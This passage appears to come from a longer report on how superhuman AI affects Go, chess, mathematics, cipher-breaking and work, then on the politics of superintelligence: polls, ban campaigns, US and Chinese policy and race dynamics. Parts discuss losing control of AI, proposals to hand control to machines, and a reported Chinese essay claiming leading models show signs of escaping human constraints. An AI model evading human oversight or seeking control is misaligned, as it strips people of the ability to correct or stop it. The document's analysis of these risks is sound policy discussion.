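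Strong chess programs have also made players suspicious of one another. In 2022 Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, withdrew from a tournament after losing to a nineteen-year-old whom he suspected of cheating. Nobody found evidence that his opponent had cheated in that game, but players who do unusually well must now expect to be suspected of cheating.

### What Go players gained and what Lee Sedol lost

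Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players in history, lost four games out of five to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in March 2016. He retired in November 2019, aged 36, and told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He had also fallen out with South Korea's association of professional players, so AI may not have been the only reason he retired. In 2024 he told *The New York Times* that he could no longer enjoy the game. By his account, he had lost the chance to be the best, although he could still beat almost anyone and people still wanted to watch him.

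Ke Jie, then the world's top player, lost 3–0 to a stronger version in 2017. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, he said afterwards that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". The gap has grown since. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* compares players by their Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. No human has exceeded 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. The human's expected share of the points is

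1 / (1 + 10^((5185 − 3900)/400)),

or about one game in 1,600. This is a rough figure, because a program that beats every human can only earn such a rating against other programs.

Professional Go players nevertheless began to play better. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The program estimated the player's chance of winning after the actual move and after the move the program would have chosen. If the program's move gave a 55 percent chance and the player's gave 52, the player's move was 3 percentage points worse. The calculation used 58 billion simulated game patterns, about 10,000 for every move.

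The professionals' decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs arrived. Shin and colleagues also counted novel moves, which no one in the records had played before in the same situation. These became more common and more strongly linked to good play. The programs seem to have encouraged players to abandon traditional openings and try something else.

A before-and-after comparison alone cannot show that AI was the cause, but *Computers and chess masters* describes two further studies that help. In one, move quality stayed fairly flat until a free program appeared in early 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points, with younger players gaining much more than older ones. Even a two-point gain matters, because a player makes many such decisions in a game. In the other study, players doing military service in South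 Korea, who had no access to the program, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This is good evidence that the programs caused much of the gain.

Some of it is probably imitation. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that since 2017 human Go players have chosen the same moves as such a program much more often. In the paper's experiment with a planning puzzle, each participant saw the previous participant's solution. People who saw an algorithm's solution did better than usual, but the gain soon disappeared as people passed solutions to one another. Go players avoid this problem because they can return to the program every day.

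People may also be able to learn the reasons behind a machine's moves. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes a search for ideas that the chess program AlphaZero used and people did not. Four leading grandmasters studied examples of these ideas and then did better on new puzzles based on them. Even some of the best players in the world had something to learn, but four people are too few to show how well this would work for everyone else.

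### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians had a few months to get used to stronger machines, compared with decades for chess players. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts, each of which solved a well-known open problem, according to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026).

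Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude on 20 November. This conjecture from 1859 says, roughly, that prime numbers never stray too far from their expected distribution. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026) points out in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written.

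Within a day, dozens of people had run the code. They used two independent tools to confirm that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis and not an easier one, and several separately written programs to check the logic. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) then certified the proof as correct.

Mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but don't yet understand the proof. Claude's explanation runs to more than 250,000 pages. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be something people can share and learn from, so this does not count as one.

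Hundreds of theorems begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and mathematicians can now drop the "if". But De Toffoli and Duede are right that people wanted more than this from a proof, and they may get it soon. A 76,000-line version, more than 200 times shorter than the earlier one, appeared on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

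### What the mathematicians object to

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and others, 2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems, but object that AI companies treat solving problems as the goal, when for mathematicians it is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding.

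Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy for progress in mathematical understanding, because nobody could do it without new ideas. Other mathematicians then studied those ideas, simplified them over years of talks and discussion, and eventually put them in textbooks. If a machine solves hundreds of problems in quick succession, the ideas may remain hidden in its solutions. Supervisors also choose problems to develop their students' skills, and a student learns little from a problem that a model solves overnight.

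The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, answered in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that what counts as understanding has always changed. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully understand. The precedent is fair, though people wrote those pages and somebody understood each part. The Oxford mathematician András Juhász, who admits to fearing for his own job, argues in *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that people should preserve the human ability to understand mathematics, but should not keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

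Juhász is right about the problems, but the ability is hard to keep without them. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told *The Washington Post* that there was a chance of a world in which "human expertise in mathematics is totally lost" (reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Go players can practise on a game that machines have mastered, but doctoral students in mathematics have traditionally had to prove something new.

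Undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology planned a "Mathathon", in which 100 teams would use AI to attack open problems. Tasmin Chu, a doctoral student there who had called language models "an existential threat to the mathematical community" (Coda Story), drafted a letter against it. About 2,000 mathematicians signed, and about 2,000 other people applied to take part or judge. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the two sides agreed that the event would instead seek new proofs of old results. Participants would have 40 hours, and some teams would then spend two months improving and writing up their work with mentors. The new format fits the declaration's aims because it rewards a clearer explanation instead of the first answer. AI may get better at explaining too, but students would still learn from explaining results themselves.

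### Who gets the credit

Mathematicians had tried to settle the question of credit before the autumn. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), published on 2 June with the International Mathematical Union's endorsement, reserves authorship for humans. It had 37 signatories on its first day, according to The Next Web, and thousands by November.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not reserve authorship for humans. *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*, a November 2026 article in Quanta Magazine, reports that OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author. Some mathematicians also refused to sign the Leiden Declaration because they thought an AI system that produced a valid proof could deserve authorship. *Quick clarification on authorship*, a post on the blog Silicon Reckoner, replies that keeping authorship human is a political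 choice and does not follow from the meaning of "author".

Naming only humans as authors is a political choice, made for practical reasons. Universities appoint and promote people for what they have proved, and an author has to answer for mistakes. Claude does not need a job and cannot answer for a mistake as a professor can. But if a mathematician is the sole author of a proof that a model found, a hiring committee will think too highly of the mathematician. A clear statement of who did what would prevent this better than any rule about who can be named as an author.

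Such statements are becoming normal. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* reports that the share had been 4 percent in April. In August, 6 percent of papers credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. By late November, about half of new papers disclosed a contribution from AI, according to the Quanta article. Part of the rise may be greater openness, since authors who hid their use of AI in April might have felt free to mention it in November.

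### Old ciphers and the loss of being first

Hardly anyone makes a living from amateur code-breaking, so worries about meaning are easier to separate from worries about jobs and status there than in research mathematics. *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times, describes how Carter Church, a 27-year-old AI engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read a coded letter written to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809. The model took six hours to do work that might have taken weeks without digital tools, and Church needed to know "very little" about code-breaking or the period.

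Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, checked the solution. AI has solved most of the ciphers on the list since mid-September. Tomokiyo is excited about the solutions but has mixed feelings, because AI seems to have found them so easily. A fellow code-breaker told him, "I feel useless."

Historians gain because they can now read letters that nobody had time to decode, and Church felt great satisfaction at the result. The people who lose are those who had spent years learning to decode such letters. A chess player can always play another game, but only one person can be the first to read a letter that has been secret for two centuries. Mathematics is like code-breaking in this respect. After the September announcement, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that human mathematicians were "forevermore dethroned as the main theorem-proving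 entities on planet earth" (Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?*, 2026).

Mathematicians differ in how much they mind the prospect of being surpassed by AI. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that several argued AI does not change why people might want to do mathematics. Someone who enjoys seeing why a theorem is true can still do so after a machine has proved it, but someone who wanted to be needed, or to be first, has lost more.

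### Blows to human pride

Sigmund Freud offered a general theory of such feelings in 1917, when he wrote that science had struck three blows at human self-love. Copernicus showed that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, and Darwin showed that people descend from animals. The third blow was Freud's own claim that unconscious wishes drive much of what people do, so the conscious self does not fully control the mind. The historian Bruce Mazlish added a fourth in *The Fourth Discontinuity* (1993), arguing that people would have to give up the belief that they are different in kind from machines.

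This idea helps explain why people grieve over a result that does them no direct harm. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects the proof to change few lives directly. Yet Yates, a mathematician, felt shivers on reading Alpöge's announcement, and compares the news to finding that a mountain outside the bedroom window has vanished overnight.

AI can harm both people's pride and their income, but Freud's theory covers only blows to pride. The discoveries of Copernicus and Darwin did not create anything that could outperform people or compete with them for work. The theory's history is also doubtful. Many medieval thinkers regarded the centre of the universe as its lowest place, with hell at the core, so leaving it was not clearly a demotion.

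Being surpassed by machines affects some people more than others, though Freud wrote as if all humanity suffered each blow together. Lee Sedol and the code-breaker who felt useless had built their lives around one ability. A club player who has always lost to grandmasters loses little when a machine beats grandmasters too, which may be why chess has remained so popular.

### Experiments on feeling replaceable

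Santoro and Monin (2023), in *The AI Effect*, tested how people react when machines threaten what seems special about humans. Some participants read an article about advances in AI, and others read one about trees. They then rated how essential twenty attributes are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to attributes that people think machines lack, such as morality and personality.

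Vallor's objection to the word "superhuman" similarly rests on the view that what matters about people lies outside the tasks machines perform. That view may be right. But people who redefine what matters about them whenever machines learn something new protect their pride without learning what machines will be unable to do.

Thinking about robot workers can also make people kinder to one another. *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) reports six studies with 3,312 participants. Reminding people of robot workers made them less prejudiced against other races and religions. In a simulated company, it also made them divide wages more equally between groups. This seems to be because differences between people look smaller next to a machine. The effect might not last if people actually lose jobs and have to compete for the work that remains.

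*Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019) distinguished the effects of being replaced on people's self-respect from the effects on their livelihood. When participants thought about other people losing their jobs, 62 percent preferred a human replacement to a robot, but only 37 percent did when the job was their own. Being replaced by a robot hurt people's sense of their own worth less than being replaced by a person, probably because they did not compare themselves with robots. But they saw a robot as a greater threat to their economic future.

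This seems to conflict with how Lee and the mathematicians reacted, possibly because the participants were mostly imagining ordinary jobs, in which few people hope to be the best in the world. Lee had judged himself by how well he played the game, and then found something that played it better than he ever could.

### How far games are a guide

Before the breakthroughs of 2026, Boston Review mocked a popular argument, which was roughly that AI would solve mathematics because mathematics is a game like Go, and AI had solved Go after people said it never could. The argument has predicted AI's abilities better than its critics expected, partly because a proof, like a game, has exact rules for deciding who has succeeded. It is a much less reliable guide to what happens to people.

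| | What other people want | What is left after a machine has done it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | a contest between people | a new game every time |
| Historical ciphers | the message | ciphers too short or obscure for AI |
| Research mathematics | the theorem, and reasons people can follow | explaining, teaching and choosing questions |
| Most paid work | the result | whatever still needs a person |

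Chess players kept their audience because spectators want to see people compete, but a customer who orders an advertisement usually just wants a good one. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2023) examines freelancers on a large online marketplace after ChatGPT appeared. Those in the most exposed occupations, such as writing, got about 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 percent less. The losses were small, but they came within months and from a model far weaker than today's.

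The mathematician Ken Ono, who left academia for an AI start-up, warned about 150 people at the University of California, Berkeley, that they might be graduating into "a profession that might not even exist". Others expect the work to change. Cepelewicz's *Mathematics may shift to more closely resemble the humanities because of AI* reports one suggestion that mathematicians will study AI's proofs as English departments study novels that others wrote, and another that they will be like pianists, who mostly play other people's music and still draw an audience. But few pianists make a living from concerts, and many support themselves by teaching.

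Research has not always been a profession. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) notes that states began to pay for pure research only in the seventeenth century. Before that, scholars relied on patrons or other work. Even afterwards, Pierre de Fermat, one of the great mathematicians of that century, was a lawyer. So human mathematics could survive the loss of most research jobs, though probably with far fewer people able to give it their full attention.

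The gains in skill may not carry over to paid work. Go players study with a program but the rules forbid them to use it during a game, whereas people at work use AI while doing the job. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), writing in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, looked at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed. But people who want to keep a skill may have to set aside time to practise it without the machine, as Go players do.

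People also have less choice at work about when to face a better machine. Lee could retire when he stopped enjoying Go, but most employees need their wages. An article on the Chinese site 虎嗅网 argues that Albert Einstein's brilliance demoralised hardly anyone because people did not have to work beside him all day. It reports that the economist Tyler Cowen expects most people to work alongside AI that knows more than they do about most of their job, and to be reminded of this every working day.

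## The political conflict over building superintelligence

Voters and governments can still affect whether companies build machines that are better than humans at nearly everything. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted decades ago that people would go to war over whether to build them.

### The war that de Garis predicted

De Garis, an Australian who spent much of his career trying to build artificial brains, wrote a first version of the forecast in May 1989 and published it as *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990). He later expanded it into a book, published in 2005. An "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", is a machine of godlike intelligence. *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), an early version of the book, divides humanity into two camps. Cosmists want to build artilects and think that stopping at the human level would be a "cosmic tragedy". Terrans fear that artilects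 would care about people as little as people care about mosquitoes, and think the only way to avoid the risk entirely is never to build artilects.

De Garis's 2008 summary, *The Artilect War*, adds a third camp, the Cyborgs, who want to become artilects by adding machine parts to their own brains. In its account of how the war would start, household robots become cleverer every year until their owners become frightened. Political parties form around the camps, and some opponents assassinate the heads of AI companies and burn down robot factories. The Terrans must act before an artilect is finished, because it would easily defeat them. They seize the world government that de Garis expected by mid-century and begin killing Cosmists, who have expected the attack and armed themselves.

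De Garis expected billions of deaths because he extended the trend in war deaths to the late twenty-first century. He put the toll at 1 million for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second. The toll therefore grew 50 to 100 times from the Napoleonic Wars to the Second World War, and the same growth again would give between 2.5 and 10 billion deaths. But three wars are a poor basis for a trend, and no war since 1945 has come near the toll of either world war.

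### What he got right and wrong

De Garis was right about the rivalry between the United States and China. He wrote in 2001 that neither country's defence ministry could risk letting the other develop more intelligent machines, and that commercial demand would make the work even harder to stop. He also foresaw, from his own experience, that some builders would fear what they were building. He felt "religious awe" at the prospect of artilects and terror at what they might do, but he continued his work.

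He was wrong about what would alarm people. Household robots are still rare, and much of the conflict in the United States so far has been over electricity, water and land. Huxiu's Chinese commentary *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (roughly "We must not let Silicon Valley's talk of an AI brake scare us", 2026) gives some figures on the opposition. In a Gallup survey in March 2026, seven in ten Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, while opposition to a local nuclear power station never went above 63 percent. Public opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of the year. About 78 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters opposed local data centres, as did 63 percent of Donald Trump's.

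No Cosmist or Terran party has appeared either. Before the November 2026 American elections, candidates from both main parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI decided few votes outside some local contests, although campaign groups favoring stricter safety rules did well and the industry's groups did badly.

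| | De Garis's forecast | The United States in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What alarms the public | clever household robots | job losses, data centres, chatbots, loss of control |
| How opinion divides | about evenly | large majorities for more control |
| Parties | one for each camp | critics of AI in both main parties |
| What opponents demand | that nobody ever build it | often a ban that ends when certain conditions are met |
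| What supporters say they want | godlike beings, even at the risk of extinction | mostly machines that serve people |

The last row matters most for his forecast of war. A Cosmist and a Terran could agree that artilects have a one in five chance of killing everyone and still be enemies, because the Cosmist thinks building them is worth that risk. Most people who build AI today say they want humans to survive and stay in charge, and their opponents want the same thing but do not believe the builders can achieve it.

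### What the public wants

De Garis based his belief in an even split on votes he used to hold at the end of his talks. He asked whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might decide to wipe people out, and the result was usually between 60/40 and 40/60. People who come to a lecture on godlike machines are probably more attracted to them than other people are.

Polls of the American public are much more one-sided. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, polled about 2,000 adults in autumn 2025. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 73 percent wanted robust regulation. Only 5 percent supported the current situation, which the institute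 described as unregulated development.

The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That does not follow, because the 95 percent include people who had no opinion and people who might be happy with a regulated race.

Organisations with less of a stake in the answer have found similar concern. In a September 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research centre, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast, and respondents had little confidence in either party to manage it (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*,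 published on 30 September 2026, 73 percent were concerned about AI as a possible threat to human survival, but respondents were much more worried about people using AI to do harm than about AI itself threatening them.

Support for an outright ban is harder to measure. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) describes a September poll on a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The week before the November elections, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that just over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent systems. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

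A random sample of 1,000 people is normally accurate to within about 3 percentage points, so chance cannot explain most of these differences. The polls asked different questions, and someone who likes what AI is doing for science can consistently support a pause, oppose a permanent halt and reject superintelligence. Most respondents had probably not thought much about superintelligence before a pollster mentioned it, so their answers may change as they hear more about it. The safest conclusion is that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly and under human control. These polls do not measure opinion in other countries.

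### How many researchers want succession

Nobody has a good measure of how many AI researchers would welcome succession. The large surveys of the field have covered when machines will overtake people and how dangerous that will be, but not whether it would be good. The only figures are guesses. Andrew Critch estimates that 1 to 10 percent of developers accept human extinction, and Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community favour handing over control.

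A modest survey could give a much better estimate of how many researchers would accept human extinction for the sake of a better successor. If 10 percent of 1,000 randomly chosen researchers said they would, the true figure would probably lie between 8 and 12 percent. The answers would have to be anonymous, and the question would have to distinguish humans losing control from humans dying out. Even 1 percent could matter if it included the people who run the companies, so the survey would also need to ask about seniority.

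### Why experts disagree

If builders and critics mostly want humans to survive, they must disagree about something else. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), first posted in December 2025 and revised the following September, tries to identify that disagreement. The study used several language models to analyse interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many prominent AI researchers and executives. The models identified each guest's conclusions and the stated and unstated premises behind them, then sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. Two people checked the results for thirty of the speakers.

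The corpus contains 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 are optimistic and 106 pessimistic. Koçak and colleagues formed 9,182 pairs, each matching an optimistic conclusion with a pessimistic one by a different speaker, and found a real contradiction in 82 percent of them. For each contradictory pair, they looked for the "root" disagreements, those that would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

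Yann LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with countermeasures keeping pace, much as spam filters keep pace with spam. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanently safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and says that extinction allows no second chance. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast machines will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

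The same pattern holds across the pairs:

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.1% |

The two columns differ because people disagree about some types of premise more often than others. Causes and forecasts account for about two-thirds of the root disagreements. In the debate about jobs, forecasts alone account for nearly half. Values seem to matter more when guests discuss AI companions, because some guests doubt that a relationship with a machine can be real, but that sample is too small to be sure.

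A podcast's guests are not a random sample of experts, and language models may misread what speakers leave unsaid. The study also sorts people by whether they think AI is dangerous, so it would not detect a dispute between someone who dreads human extinction and someone who welcomes it. The argument between Derek Shiller and the defenders of loyalty to humanity is entirely about values. But that argument involves far fewer people, and it seems that evidence could narrow the main public dispute.

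Koçak and colleagues warn that people who campaign for years as optimists or pessimists may come to treat their forecast as part of who they are, and that new evidence would then persuade them less.

### Whether a handover would provoke violence

In October 2026 Émile Torres asked whether handing control to machines might start a war. Torres was criticizing Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a handover around 2040. Torres says supporters of such plans describe the world before and after the handover but have not thought through the transition. Torres presents the war as a hypothesis, and supports only debate and persuasion in response to AI utopianism.

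According to Torres, practically all of the world's 8.3 billion people oppose letting AI take over, while a tiny group with enormous influence supports it. Supporters may expect people to change their minds once they understand what a machine-run world would offer. Torres thinks Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, hinted at this in an interview with the comedian Jon Stewart, who flatly rejected the idea. Torres rejects it too, arguing that most people don't want to live as software or settle other galaxies.

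The figure of 8.3 billion is rhetoric, since nobody has asked most of these people. If 5 percent were in favour, that would be more than 400 million people. But the worry about violence does not depend on the exact number, because even if only one person in 100,000 were prepared to use force, that would be 83,000 people.

Opposition alone does not lead to war, since plenty of unpopular governments have ruled for decades without a revolt. People are more likely to turn to violence when they think they are about to lose something for good and have no other way to prevent it. A permanent handover of power to machines could seem like such a loss, particularly if a few companies carried it out without a vote. Opponents would also know that resisting afterwards would be hopeless, which is why de Garis had his Terrans strike first. They would have much less reason to fight a handover that voters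 had approved and could reverse.

Gradual disempowerment might never provoke a revolt, because there would be no single day on which people lost control. Violence against AI projects would probably backfire, because governments would guard the laboratories more closely and do more of the work in secret, where the public would have even less influence over it.

### Demands for a ban

The best-known peaceful demand is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, among the signatories. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser,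 also signed, as did Yoshua Bengio, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore and a former chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures soon after the launch.

De Garis's Terrans would have found the statement too weak, because it allowed for the ban to end. Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said it only required adequate safety measures from an industry that admits its product might kill everyone, and was not even a moratorium in the usual sense.

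Both conditions would be hard to apply. Getting 90 percent of AI researchers to agree is much harder than getting 60 percent, and public support in the United States would not show that people in India agreed. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. That is a lower bar than greatly exceeding the best minds in nearly every field, and it doesn't specify which tasks count. A law would need something inspectors could check, such as the amount of computing power a company uses to train a model.

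A second campaign targeted one company, Anthropic. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, and included Steven Pinker, who doubts that superintelligence would want to kill everyone. People with such different views can agree that a company has not kept its word without agreeing on what it should do instead. The statement may therefore hurt Anthropic's reputation without making a ban more likely.

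Religious leaders have also joined the argument. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV addressed AI in an encyclical, a formal letter on the teaching of the Catholic Church, which has about 1.4 billion members. In May 2025, two days after his election, he had told the cardinals that he chose his name partly because of Leo XIII, who responded to the industrial revolution with an 1891 encyclical on workers' rights, and that AI posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. People can share that concern without believing that superintelligence is near, or even possible. An encyclical can reach people who would never read an open letter from computer scientists, though it binds no company or government. One of the Pope's advisers on AI, Paolo Benanti, had already signed the Statement on Superintelligence.

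### What the American and Chinese governments are doing

Neither the United States nor China has banned superintelligence. An American executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order says this is not a licence. But the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that companies now need permission in practice.

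Early access gives officials time to test models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. It offers less protection against an intelligence explosion, because a company can use a model for its own research long before releasing it. Outsiders also find it hard to judge how well the scheme works. In November The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the government would not publish details.

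In China, an essay that month in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. Party officials read *Qiushi* to learn which views are acceptable, though an essay there is not a policy.

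Other Chinese writers suspect that calls to slow down are a trick. The commentary on Huxiu, which is one author's opinion, calls the voluntary slowdowns urged by Jakub Pachocki an "asymmetric brake", because the leader would keep its place while a country that is behind would never catch up. The author also expects international safety standards to work like earlier controls on chip-making equipment, by writing the leader's advantage into law. The author thinks China should become good at safety without letting safety slow it down.

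The objection is fair if everyone has to stop at the same moment. If American companies are six months ahead and all work stops for a year, they will still be six months ahead when it resumes. A common ceiling on ability, which Plan A proposes, would instead make the leaders wait while everyone else caught up. China should therefore find a ceiling more attractive than a freeze, and the United States might reject it for the same reason.

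### Why belief in a decisive lead drives a race

Rivals have much less reason to accept any limit if they expect the winner to take everything. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this expectation the dominance doctrine. Its supporters think that once AI does AI research, even a small lead will keep growing. The leader could then make a rival's forces useless, for example with a defence against nuclear missiles or a cyberattack that prevents retaliation. It could disarm everyone else with little harm to itself and remain dominant permanently.

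This reasoning assumes that the winner can control its superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues contrast it with the extinction doctrine, whose supporters expect similarly rapid progress but think nobody will stay in control. A third group expects AI to take over much human work without overturning the balance of power between countries.

An invented example shows how these beliefs affect a race. Two rival countries each decide whether to race or hold back. A country scores 100 if it wins a decisive lead and 60 if both hold back. It scores 0 if its rival wins, or if anyone loses control of the machines. When both race, each has an even chance of finishing first.

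| A country's expected score if it | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| holds back | 60 | 0 |
| races, with a 10% risk of losing control | 90 | 45 |
| races, with a 50% risk of losing control | 50 | 25 |

If the risk is 10 percent, a country does better to race whatever its rival does. Both countries therefore race and expect 45 each, although they would have had 60 each if both had held back. If the risk is 50 percent, a country still does better to race if its rival is racing, but it does better to hold back if its rival holds back. The latter is true whenever the risk is above 40 percent.

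That threshold depends on how much a lead is worth. If the winner got only some extra trade and prestige, worth 70 instead of 100, the threshold would be about 14 percent. So a government that believes a lead would be decisive will accept a far larger risk of disaster than one that expects an ordinary commercial advantage. Warnings like the one in *Qiushi* matter because if both governments came to believe the risk was high, each would want an agreement out of self-interest.

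The belief also creates a danger of war before anyone has built the machine. A country that expects to lose everything has a reason to sabotage or attack its rival's data centres while it still can. De Garis gave this motive to the Terrans, but it applies equally to two governments that both want superintelligence.

So far, no developer has had a lead that competitors could not close. In a pitch quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". At the end of 2026, at least three American companies are close together at the front, and Chinese developers are only months behind. A true intelligence explosion might still open up a decisive lead.

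### How belief in inevitability can fulfil itself

The invented example also shows when a belief that superintelligence is inevitable can make it so. Suppose that the risk of losing control is 50 percent, and that a government thinks there is a chance q that its rival will hold back. Holding back is worth 60q to it. Racing is worth 50q + 25(1 − q), so holding back is better only if

60q > 25 + 25q,

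which means that q must be above about 71 percent. Two governments that are 80 percent sure of each other will both hold back. If they are only 60 percent sure they will both race, and each will then think it was right to distrust the other. Nothing else about the two cases is different. But if the risk is 10 percent they race even when they trust each other completely, so in that case the belief does no harm that ambition would not have done anyway.

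James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, describes how economic incentives can make forecasts of superintelligence self-fulfilling. *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, his December 2025 essay in the magazine *Noema*, calls this the "manufacture of inevitability". Investors put money into AI companies because they think superintelligence is near. Researchers who might have worked on other kinds of AI follow the money, and governments put off regulation so as not to hold back their own companies. All this makes superintelligence more likely, and the progress then looks like proof that the forecast was right. O'Sullivan adds that forecasts of five to twenty years are especially useful to companies, because the date is close enough to justify huge spending now and too distant for anyone to be held to it.

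O'Sullivan thinks that the warnings of extinction help the companies too, by making them look indispensable and drawing attention away from harm that AI is already doing, such as the software that sets the pace of work in warehouses. This part of the essay is less convincing, because several of the people who warn most loudly want the companies to stop, and Sam Altman warned of extinction before OpenAI existed. O'Sullivan also treats human-level AI as a goal that keeps moving further away. That was a reasonable reading of the previous seventy years, but in the year after he wrote, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and some forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier.

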